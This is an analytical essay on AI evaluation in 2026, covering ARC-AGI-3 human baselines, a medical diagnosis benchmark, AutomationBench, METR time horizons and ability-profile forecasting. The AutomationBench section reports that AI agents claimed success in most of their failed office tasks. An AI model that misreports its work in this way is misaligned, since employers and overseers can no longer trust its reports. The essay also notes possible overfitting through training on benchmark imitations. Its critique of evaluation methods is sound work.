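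TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The two scores come from different harnesses, and the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. TNW is right about this, but its headline overstates the harness's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% when OpenAI gave it the same kind of memory, although on different games. The adapter also contains no strategies for the games. Most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% must therefore come from Astra.

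Results from weaker models support the same conclusion. In ARC Prize's competition, entrants must run freely available models on one graphics card without internet access. The first milestone winner scored 1.21 out of 100 on the hidden games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a score of 16.53 with a harness that identifies objects and spatial relations in each picture before the model chooses a move. This was a large improvement, but the small model still scored far below Astra, even with a harness designed for the benchmark. The hardware limits and a nine-hour deadline probably explain some of the gap.

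Banwait also suggests that poor scores reflect trouble with perception more than planning, because models normally receive the grid as text. In one trial on the opening level of ls20, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after 200 to 300 actions when given rows of numbers, but succeeded in 12 to 24 when given a picture. A single trial is weak evidence, and Astra's results show that a strong enough model can manage without special help with perception.

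### What the designers conclude

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed people by the test's measure of efficiency.

ARC Prize acknowledged that this contradicted its forecast. The designers had thought that an AI might finish a game but would explore much more than a person. They still see this in brute-force systems, but the leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do once they understand it.

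A score of 50% could come from a model that finishes every level with about 40% more actions than a person, or from one that plays half the games perfectly and makes no progress in the rest. The first model learns somewhat slowly, while the second has gaps in what it can learn. The total score doesn't distinguish the two, but the replays and level scores do.

ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was an AGI. As it pointed out, it had said at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

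The designers set out this limitation beforehand, so they have not simply changed their standard afterward. But their earlier claims gave the test more weight than their later caution suggests. When ARC Prize published its data on human players in spring 2026, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It was using the gap between people and machines as evidence that AGI had not arrived. Astra's results removed that evidence, so someone who still denies that AGI has arrived needs a different argument, such as that people can learn another skill that the model can't.

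### Was the test too bounded?

One reading of the results is that the test covered too little. Its games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player can therefore write a program that reproduces the game exactly and rehearse moves in it without making them in the real game. With a harness that let it run code, Astra did this in a maze game called tu93. It wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where the guards would go. A manager can't rehearse a difficult meeting in the same way, because colleagues may react differently each time and the goal may change halfway through.

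The games are also short, usually taking people no more than 20 minutes, and each has a solution that a first-time player can find. But many important skills take months to learn, and a scientist may work for years on a question that turns out to have no answer.

A stronger version of this reading is that Astra is good only at ARC-style games, perhaps because OpenAI trained it on thousands of imitations. The launch paper describes such training as a form of overfitting and includes a commitment to discount the resulting scores as far as possible. Outsiders have trouble detecting this kind of training, and ARC Prize's report on Astra gives no information about whether OpenAI did it.

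Results on a different test make this version less likely. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, is a set of text games with hidden rules. In one, the player asks whether strings of symbols fit a rule, then classifies new ones and loses a life for each mistake. Zeng and colleagues gave Astra the 21 public games. With a basic harness, it won 11 at medium effort and 19 at maximum effort. With Schema, it won all 21 at maximum effort. The games look nothing like coloured grids and came out shortly before Astra, so Astra probably had little chance to train on them.

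Zeng and colleagues also tested Astra on MazeBench, in which players collect gems over tens of thousands of moves. With Schema, a harness that stores what Astra has learned as a program, Astra matched the median of the 50 best human players. This is some evidence that Astra can keep learning for much longer than an ARC game lasts, but only with such a harness.

The test was therefore limited in scope, but Astra's success did not depend on the test's format. Astra seems to have a fairly general ability to work out the hidden rules of small, predictable worlds. Neither DiG-bench nor MazeBench shows whether it learns equally well when the rules change or when success is a matter of judgement.

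### How much of the learning definition has a machine met?

The other reading is that AI has now largely met ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires an AI to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. In September, a machine learned new games in fewer actions than a typical person, and the games were designed so that earlier knowledge would help as little as possible.

The evidence for this reading is strongest on the amount of experience needed. One of the clearest differences between people and machines used to be that people needed only a few examples. Astra needed less experience than people did on games that, as far as anyone knows, it had not seen before. This result is much better evidence of efficient learning than a high score on the older puzzles, because testers can measure experience directly by counting actions.

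Efficiency can also mean using less computing power or money, but the designers chose to measure only actions. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, which is roughly 20 to 27 times as much as a person. The comparison is rough because the payments to people mainly covered their time. On energy alone, the human advantage would be much larger. ARC Prize estimates that electricity equivalent to the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

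Chollet's own formula would also account for what Astra knew at the start. The games limit the advantage of prior knowledge by using only simple concepts and new rules, but they don't measure it. Any earlier practice on similar games would therefore make Astra look more efficient than it was.

The word "any" is the hardest part to satisfy. Fifty-five short games are a tiny sample of the skills people can acquire, and the designers selected them for being easy to score and quick to learn. A system that succeeds on them will probably succeed on other short games. Its success is much weaker evidence that it could learn a trade, which requires remembering lessons for months, practising with real materials and noticing mistakes that no score reveals. The games also don't test whether a skill lasts, because the player never returns to a game after a week away.

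It is therefore reasonable to say that AI has met the definition for quickly learning the rules of small, self-contained tasks, but not yet for the full range of skills a person can learn. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. A more direct test of the definition would be to teach people and a model the same new skill, such as a language invented for the purpose, over several weeks. Testers could count the lessons each needed, then test a month later what they remembered.

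## Are human scores a fair yardstick?

ARC Prize compared GPT-6 Astra with the median player among those who finished each level of ARC-AGI-3, and concluded that the model had surpassed people. The human standard would have been much lower if ARC Prize had also counted the players who gave up. Most claims that an AI system has reached "human level" depend on similar choices about which people to test, under what conditions, and how to combine their results.

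### Who solved the ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public (the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, counts 486) at a centre in San Francisco, without telling them the games were for testing AI. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for every game the player solved. Players had one attempt at each game, although they could restart a level. Staff asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

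ARC Prize's main claim from the study is that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game solved it. No single person solved them all. On average, players attempted six games and played for less than an hour, so the figure describes the group's combined results.

In the results ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, individual players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. One game, lp85, accounted for 54 of the attempts but only 15 of the successes, and giving every game equal weight raises the average success rate to 45%. Most attempts failed in 15 of the 25 games. Results varied widely between games, from r11l, which all ten players solved, to bp35, which only two of 14 solved.

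The rule of two solvers is also fairly easy to meet by chance. If each of ten players had only a 10% chance of solving a game, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of them would solve it. A game that meets the rule is therefore possible for people, but may not be easy for them.

The next table uses ka59, a game with seven levels, to show how much the method of combining results can matter. Of the ten players, three finished all seven levels, one finished six, one finished five, two finished one, and three finished none. The last two rows weight the levels as the AI score does and assume that each player matched the baseline on every level they finished.

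| Method | Human score on ka59 |
|---|---|
| Did at least two players solve it? | 100% |
| Share of players who solved it | 30% |
| Average player's score | 44% |
| Median player's score | 29% |

An AI system's score is its average over all the games, so the third row is the closest equivalent for people. The claim of 100% is based on the first row.

However, the 42% success rate may underestimate what people can do. Half of the failed attempts ended within about six minutes, long before the time limit. Stuck players could earn more by moving on to an easier game than by persisting. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, but the incentive to give up applied to everyone.

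### A baseline made up of finishers

The efficiency baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among the players who finished, or the slower of the middle two if an even number finished. Suppose ten people try a level, six give up, and the other four finish in 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions. The baseline is 50. A model that takes 50 actions gets full marks for matching the typical human, but it has done better than seven of the ten people.

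This makes the standard stricter than the word "median" suggests, especially on late levels, which fewer people reach. A typical member of the public would not have scored 100% either, so the AI scores below 1% in March 2026 exaggerated the gap between AI and that person, though it was still very large.

Counting only finished levels can make a system look more capable than it is. In one run on the public games, Banwait's harness used a median of 0.77 times the human baseline number of actions on the levels it finished, but it finished only 143 of the 183 levels and scored 59.4%.

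ARC Prize dropped its original baseline, the second-best player, partly because luck could affect the result. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest route before the player had any way of knowing it would. A player who guessed right could set a standard that good reasoning alone would not reach.

If ten people finish a level, the new baseline is the sixth-best player's action count instead of the second-best's. If the sixth-best player took 34 actions and the second-best took 22, a model that takes 34 scores 100%, up from 42% under the old baseline. When only two or three people finish, as on the last level of five of the 25 public games, the baseline is still the second-best player's count. The new baseline therefore raised scores least on the hardest levels, which count most. This may partly explain why the scoring changes of April 2026 had so little effect on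 total scores.

The human players were also timed, while the models could think without a time limit, and no baseline corrects for this difference. Both got the same short prompt, which told them to win but not to save moves. With a clock running, it made sense for people to press a key and see what happened instead of thinking for a minute. Some of Astra's advantage in actions may come from this difference, and ARC Prize could find out how much by paying players for using fewer moves.

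### Four human scores for ARC-AGI-2

The older puzzles have a similar problem. ARC Prize's leaderboard gave human scores of 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2, but these were measured differently, so they don't show that people find the second set easier. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the 98% was one person's score, while the 100% came from a two-solver rule like the one for the games, under which even a partial solution counted.

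The post estimates that the average participant solved at most 53% of the puzzles used to score commercial AI models. It also found higher averages of 75% in ARC Prize's technical report and 60% on ARC Prize's website. The 75% seems to come mostly from easier training puzzles, and the website did not make clear which puzzles the 60% covered. GPT-5.2's score of 52.9% therefore put it either about halfway to human level or already there.

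Ambiguous puzzles are unlikely to be the main reason people did badly, although the post described this as possible. If most puzzles had two equally good answers, even a perfect solver would have matched the official answer only about half the time, but GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026. More likely, many people found the puzzles too hard or not worth the effort, since the pay was much the same as for the later games.

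A separate study of ARC-AGI-1, which the post also describes, found the same gap between a group and its members. The 1,729 people recruited online solved 64% of the public evaluation puzzles on average, but at least one of the ten people who tried each puzzle solved it in 99% of cases.

### Doctors with and without reference books

Researchers who use expert baselines must also decide what help the experts should have. In October 2026, Microsoft published a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step, and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The difficult section of the test used 304 puzzling cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

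*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked. The doctor or AI system started with two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions, ordered medical tests and committed to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file released a finding only when asked for it. If a medical test's result was not in the file, the model made up a plausible one, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the result didn't matter to the diagnosis.

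Another language model marked the diagnoses, which could have favoured the AI system. To check this, Microsoft's doctors marked 112 diagnoses, half from people and half from the system. They disagreed with the model on five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly. Its lead over doctors depended on whether they could use references. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians, while the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) describes it as up to 3.7 times as accurate. The larger figure compares MAI-DxO with doctors who worked without references. Doctors did better with textbooks and web search, and MAI-DxO was then 2.3 times as accurate.

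| Comparison group | Correct on the hard cases | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| General physicians without references | 22% | What one doctor can do from memory |
| General physicians with textbooks and web search | 36% | What one doctor can do with ordinary aids |
| Specialists in the relevant field | Not tested | Whether the system knows more than the best-informed doctors |
| A hospital team | Not tested | Whether the system improves on how hospitals handle such cases |

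Of the two groups of doctors Microsoft tested, the aided group is the fairer comparison. The models behind MAI-DxO were trained on a great deal of medical writing, so a doctor without books is at a disadvantage that has little to do with reasoning. Few doctors face that disadvantage at work.

The Korean report also relays a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle such hard cases. A general physician who suspects a rare blood disorder can refer the patient to a haematologist, but a good referral earns no credit on the test. Comparing the system with specialists would be difficult, because assigning a haematologist to a case reveals that the problem is probably in the blood. A better test would let general physicians choose whom to consult, then score the final diagnosis. This would show whether the system can outperform a group that pools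 its knowledge, rather than one person who has to cover all of medicine.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play a team of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading theory and one who vetoes wasteful tests. This simulated team probably explains little of MAI-DxO's lead in accuracy. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without the team and 79.9% with it. The team mainly cut the estimated cost of visits and tests, from $7,850 to $2,397 per case.

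The gap also depends on the choice of cases. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%, so its lead fell from 47 points to 33. Another study in *Science*, described by Human Progress, found a smaller gap in early emergency cases, with about 67% for the AI model and 50% to 55% for physicians. That result did not show that AI was better at emergency care. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should provide better evidence about practice than these simulations.

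### When the answer key disagrees with people

Some benchmarks claim to test human-like abilities but have no human scores. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) checked nine benchmarks on topics such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs, all with answer keys that give one correct answer per question. They took 30 questions from each benchmark and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people recruited online.

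On average, people agreed with the answer key only 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions, 73% on irony and 72% on whether an action was morally permissible. It was 45% on whether a remark was supportive, below the 50% expected from guessing.

One of those remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The answer key labels it unsupportive. People rated it 69 out of 100 on average, where 100 meant definitely supportive. A model that judged the remark as most people do would be marked wrong, and a model with a perfect score on the whole benchmark would often disagree with people.

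An answer key can be right even when people disagree. If a story makes clear what a character knows, people who get the character's beliefs wrong have probably misread it. But no such fact settles whether a joke is dark or a remark is supportive, so Ying and colleagues are right that human responses are the only sensible standard for questions like these.

A human-level system gets as many answers right as people do, while a human-like one also shares their mistakes, doubts and disagreements. A calculator that makes no mistakes is at least human-level at arithmetic but not at all human-like. Deciding whether AI can replace an accountant requires evidence that it is human-level, while using it to simulate voters requires evidence that it is human-like.

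Averages are especially misleading for the second purpose. In 2015, some people saw the dress in a widely shared photograph as blue and black, and others saw it as white and gold. A model that gave each answer a 50% chance would match the average response but hardly any individual's, because most people were certain of what they saw.

### What testers should report

Ying and colleagues make five recommendations for tests of human-like ability. Testers should:

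- collect responses from enough real people to give reliable results;
- compare a model with the whole spread of human responses, not only the majority view;
- let each person give a graded answer, such as 70 out of 100, and state their confidence;
- start from a full psychological account of the ability;
- use rich, realistic tasks, including ones on which people disagree.

The fourth recommendation addresses the habit of testing a broad ability with one famous task. A review of research on young children found 220 tasks and measures for theory of mind, but many AI benchmarks use only the Sally-Anne test. In that test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look.

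*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, offers more practical guidance. Under this standard, developers should state how many people took the human test, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. Developers should also describe the resources people could use and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

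Under the standard, developers should also justify any human score that is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's score. ARC Prize's figure of 100% for humans shows why this matters, because a reader who compares it with a model's average is comparing the combined successes of a group with one system's typical result. ARC Prize's human study meets most of the other requirements unusually well, with details of recruitment, pay, time limits and exclusions, and step-by-step recordings of all 342 public attempts.

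Even with better reporting, researchers still have to choose which group to use. Burnell and colleagues' sample of adults with an upper secondary education and the general physicians Microsoft used are both reasonable choices, but they suit different questions.

### Is the human level arbitrary?

Goertzel told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point." He and other early AGI researchers expected machines to pass it because they saw no reason to think human intelligence was the upper limit. ARC Prize, by contrast, calls people "our only proof point of general intelligence" and builds its tests around them.

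These claims are compatible, because Goertzel's is about where people fall on the scale of possible intelligence, and ARC Prize's is about how we know that general intelligence exists. Human performance also helps in interpreting a machine's failure, because it proves that the task is possible. If no person or machine had ever solved a puzzle, a failure might only mean that the puzzle was faulty.

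People are only one example of general intelligence, so we can't tell from them alone which of their features are essential to it. They forget most of what they read and struggle to keep ten digits in mind, but a general intelligence may not need these limits. It might also lack some human ability and make up for it in another way. The human example is therefore better evidence that general intelligence is possible than of what it requires.

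Some researchers set a standard above the human level. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn and reason much better. This standard still compares systems with people. Legg and Hutter's universal measure makes no such comparison, but nobody can compute it.

Human performance is a useful yardstick for practical decisions, because a patient needs to know whether a system would do better than the doctor who would otherwise see them. The 36% baseline is close to the right comparison for a remote clinic with one general physician and an internet connection. In a large teaching hospital, the system should be compared with a team of specialists, which Microsoft has not tested. The same system could be well above human level in the clinic and below it in the hospital.

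A single human level is harder to defend as the threshold for AGI. On the public ARC games, human success rates ranged from 14% to 100%, so a machine could outperform most people on one game and almost nobody on another. Reporting the share of a specified group that the machine outperforms on each task would be more informative, much as Burnell and colleagues propose for each faculty. Researchers would still have to choose a threshold, but readers could see which one they chose.

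### AI as an unfamiliar kind of mind

Melanie Mitchell raises a different objection. She argues that researchers should treat AI systems as an unfamiliar kind of mind and not assume that a test means the same thing for a machine as for a person. Vocational exams, for instance, rely on assumptions about people that testers would have to check for an AI system. She advises researchers to borrow the controls that psychologists use with animals and infants, and to study errors as well as successes.

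Ying and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Mitchell and the psychologist Richard Shiffrin on the pitfalls of using psychological methods to probe AI models. The Sally-Anne test shows one. A child who answers correctly has probably understood that Sally holds a false belief, but a language model may have read the test and its answer many times. Even when the story is new, the model may succeed more through skill with language than through an understanding of beliefs.

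Human-centred tests can underestimate a system's abilities as well as overestimate them. One cause of underestimation is an auxiliary demand, something a task requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. A small model may be able to distinguish a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one but fail when a tester asks it to explain its choice or reply in a set format. Ying and colleagues cite work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showing that such demands can hide the abilities of smaller models. They also cite other research which found that asking a model a question is not equivalent to directly measuring the probabilities it gives to possible answers.

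*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) names two opposite mistakes. "Artificial Mind Blindness" is failing to recognise psychological organisation in a system because it is not biological, and "Artificial Mind Projection" is inferring a human-like mind from fluent behaviour. A model that often writes "I may be wrong" encourages the second mistake, since it may sound humble even when its confidence has little to do with its accuracy.

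Comparing a system with humans is still useful, but Mitchell's argument limits what the comparison can show. If MAI-DxO diagnoses more patients correctly than a doctor under the same conditions, it is better at that task, however strange its methods are. Her argument applies to the further conclusion that the system has a doctor's judgement or will cope with situations the test left out.

The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone distinguishes performance, what a subject does on a test, from competence, what it is capable of. Researchers usually use this distinction to defend machines or animals that fail, but it applies equally to people. Someone who gave up on an ARC game after six minutes might have solved it for $50, and a doctor who missed a rare disease might have recognised it after talking to a colleague. Testers could check this by running the human test again with higher pay, more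 time or a partner. If the scores rose sharply, the original baseline would have reflected the test conditions as much as people's abilities.

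## Do ability tests predict useful work?

A company that wants AI to handle customer support can compare models by their scores on puzzles and mathematics, or on simulated support work. Published results don't show which scores better predict performance on the job, because few models have results on the same tests of both kinds, and companies rarely publish how those models then performed. Simulated work tests are probably better at predicting performance on very similar work. But they can be poor predictors for other work, and a good score can overstate what a model achieves in actual use.

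### AutomationBench

Zapier, whose software connects business apps such as email and customer databases, runs a test of office work called AutomationBench. Zapier first built the test to choose models for its own use, according to its *Introducing AutomationBench*. Shepard and Salimans (2026) explain in *AutomationBench* that the tasks are artificial but follow the outlines of real customers' workflows. Zapier picked workflows that were difficult to set up and had drawn complaints, so the tasks are harder than typical office work. A model that scores 40% on the test could therefore do better in an ordinary office.

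Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which an AI agent must record a sale to Meridian Corp and notify the right team. The sales database lists deals with three companies called Meridian. One spreadsheet contains an old and a new exchange rate, and another contains an old and a new category for the customer. The rules about whom to notify are in an email not mentioned in the request, and they require an extra message if the customer has an urgent support case. The customer does have one, but it is filed under its parent company.

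A program then checks six things in the final data, ignoring the agent's own report. The agent must have marked the right deal as won, sent the executive team the correct details, sent the support team the same details, and sent no notice to any of three other teams. The agent can't ask questions, and it fails the whole task if it fails any check.

AI agents often report success when they have failed. In one analysis by Zapier, the agent had reported success in 72% of failures with Anthropic's Opus, 84% with GPT-5.4 and 91% with Google's Gemini. An employer would therefore have to check the work itself instead of relying on the agent to report a problem.

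Scores rose quickly in 2026. The best score on 21 April was 9.9%, according to Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief*, and GPT-6 Astra reached 41.4% in September. In November, Google reported 56.3% for Gemini 4 Neon, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). Results also vary by department. In early December, the best score was 68% in marketing and operations but 43% in human resources.

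An agent's score depends heavily on the scoring rule. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of passing each of six checks, it passes 90% of the checks on average, but all six only 53% of the time. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* uses a more lenient rule, which gives credit for the share of objectives an agent completes without breaking any of the task's restrictions. Gemini 4 Neon scores 79.3% under this rule. Claude Fable 5 scored 48.6% in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but its score under the strict rule is 17.4%.

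The strict rule suits a company that wants to leave the agent unsupervised, because a notice sent to the wrong client is a failure even if the rest of the work is right. The lenient rule is more useful if an employee will review and finish the work.

### Tests that compare finished work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine industries. Professionals based its tasks on their own work, and other experts compared the AI's results with a professional's without knowing which was which. Expert comparison suits documents such as reports and presentations, which a program can't easily mark as right or wrong.

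Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which models can browse the web and use a computer's command line. Blind comparisons between pairs of results give each model an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess. A model rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons. The ratings rank the models by the quality of their work, but don't measure whether that work is good enough to send to a client. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) points out, although the company defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

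*Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026) describes another test of professional work, which Google introduced in November 2026. Agents have to read visually complex files, such as architectural drawings and clinical scans, and produce what a professional would. *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 73.3% on the 200 tasks and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 71.9%, with Fable costing six times as much. With 200 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so the difference is negligible. Rijo also questions whether buyers should rely on a test built by a company that sells one of the models. That concern is reasonable, though a competitor's model ranked first on this test.

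### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

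For most tasks, METR pays experienced professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI then attempts each task six times, and a program usually marks the results. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

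Requiring higher reliability makes the horizon much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's estimates for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.8, which is enough to calculate the rest of the curve.

| Chance of success | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 26% | 8 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
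| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Still, the table shows why the same model can seem impressive to a researcher who needs one success in two attempts and useless to a payroll department that needs nearly every attempt to succeed.

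A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could identify the first group could safely hand over those tasks, as in Narayanan's example of an agent that is right 70% of the time.

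Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily with length outside that range. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls between 2 and 30 minutes, where a slight change in reliability can change the estimate a lot.

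A different problem with long horizons is the shortage of good data. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

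In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

### One model, many scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. The table compares it with four other models, using scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests complex command-line work, and OpenAI lists Agents' Last Exam as a test of computer use.

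| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% | 73.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 37.3% | 44.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | – | 55.5% | 53.6% | 48.7% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% | 26.9% | 18.1% | 17.4% |

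Astra's 56-point gap between mathematics and office work is evidence against the strong claim that a model able to solve very hard mathematics problems can do any routine office task. It doesn't show how much better Astra is at mathematics than at work, because the two percentages are not on the same scale. The mathematics score comes from problems with a single answer, while the office score comes from tasks that were chosen for their difficulty and that a model fails if it makes one mistake. Astra shows no such gap on a different pair of tests, scoring 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

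One test helps forecast another if models that do better on the first also do better on the second. The two Fable models tied on FrontierMath, but Fable 5.1 scored 14 points higher on AutomationBench. Opus 5 was last in mathematics but beat Sol and Fable 5 at office work. Across the five models, AutomationBench scores correlate at 0.53 with FrontierMath scores and at 0.89 with Terminal-Bench scores. These correlations seem to support the view that a work test predicts other work better than an ability test does.

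However, five models are far too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95% interval runs from −0.67 to 0.96 for FrontierMath and from about 0 to 0.99 for Terminal-Bench. OpenAI gives Sol 18.1% on AutomationBench, but a launch-day post by Wade Foster of Zapier, republished by eChai Ventures, gives it 28.8%. With Foster's figure, the correlations become 0.51 for FrontierMath and 0.58 for Terminal-Bench, and the work test's advantage almost disappears. Fable 5.1's score also partly reflects Opus 5's work, because Opus 5 handled about 40% of the tasks after a safety filter blocked Fable.

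Researchers could distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.9 by giving all three tests to about 30 models under the same conditions. They could then check which test also predicted how often real employers accepted the models' work.

### Forecasts from ability profiles

A forecaster can ask what abilities a task requires and whether the model has them, instead of comparing total scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They rated questions from 63 kinds of task on 18 scales of how much each question demands, for example in reasoning, attention or knowledge of a particular field, and tested 15 language models.

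A model's results on the rated questions give its ability profile. Its ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, just as its time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A statistical program trained on the ratings and a model's past results predicts whether the model will answer a new question correctly. These predictions were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They were also better than predictions based directly on the questions' wording, especially for unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

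If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a forecaster who always predicts success is right 80% of the time, so an accuracy of 88% can be less impressive than it sounds. But the advantage on unfamiliar tasks is important, because employers often have tasks that have no benchmark. The approach also avoids part of the problem that Hou and colleagues found with human groupings of abilities. It uses each model's own results to identify which demands cause errors, so it does not need to assume that a model's abilities are correlated in the way a person's are.

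The study predicted answers to test questions, not the results of long assignments. An agent that takes 20 steps, each with a 97% chance of being right, finishes without an error only 54% of the time. It may notice and correct a mistake, or build on it for hours. To forecast success on the Meridian task, a profile would have to cover how well the agent searches, reads, calculates and catches its own errors.

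Less evidence supports Google DeepMind's ten-faculty framework. Burnell and colleagues only "hypothesize" that the faculties capture what a general system needs, and they recommend testing systems on real workflows to predict economic effects. They see ability tests mainly as a way to explain failures and improve models.

### Did the ARC puzzles give early warning?

The strongest claim for an ability test comes from ARC Prize. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the organization's first two sets of puzzles signalled the arrival of useful reasoning models between late 2024 and late 2025. The puzzles detected the advance made by OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, and the paper says ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to identify this advance precisely. The same technique later made coding agents good enough to sell widely.

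The timing supports the puzzle designers' account. A buyer who looked only at knowledge tests in 2024 might have thought the new models were a small improvement, whereas the puzzles showed that the models could do something new. But this is one case, and the designers described it afterwards. Their account would be more convincing if they had predicted which kinds of work would improve, and by how much.

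The rise in scores during 2025 is also harder to interpret. The same paper suggests that the best models had trained on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles, so some of the rise may reflect practice. Coding agents had a similar advantage, since developers can check code automatically and train models on the results. Puzzle scores and coding may therefore have improved together partly because both have answers that are easy to check, and the puzzles might not predict progress on work that lacks such answers.

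A test can also detect a new kind of model but fail to rank later models. The five models in OpenAI's table score within six points of one another on ARC-AGI-2, but their scores on AutomationBench span 24 points.

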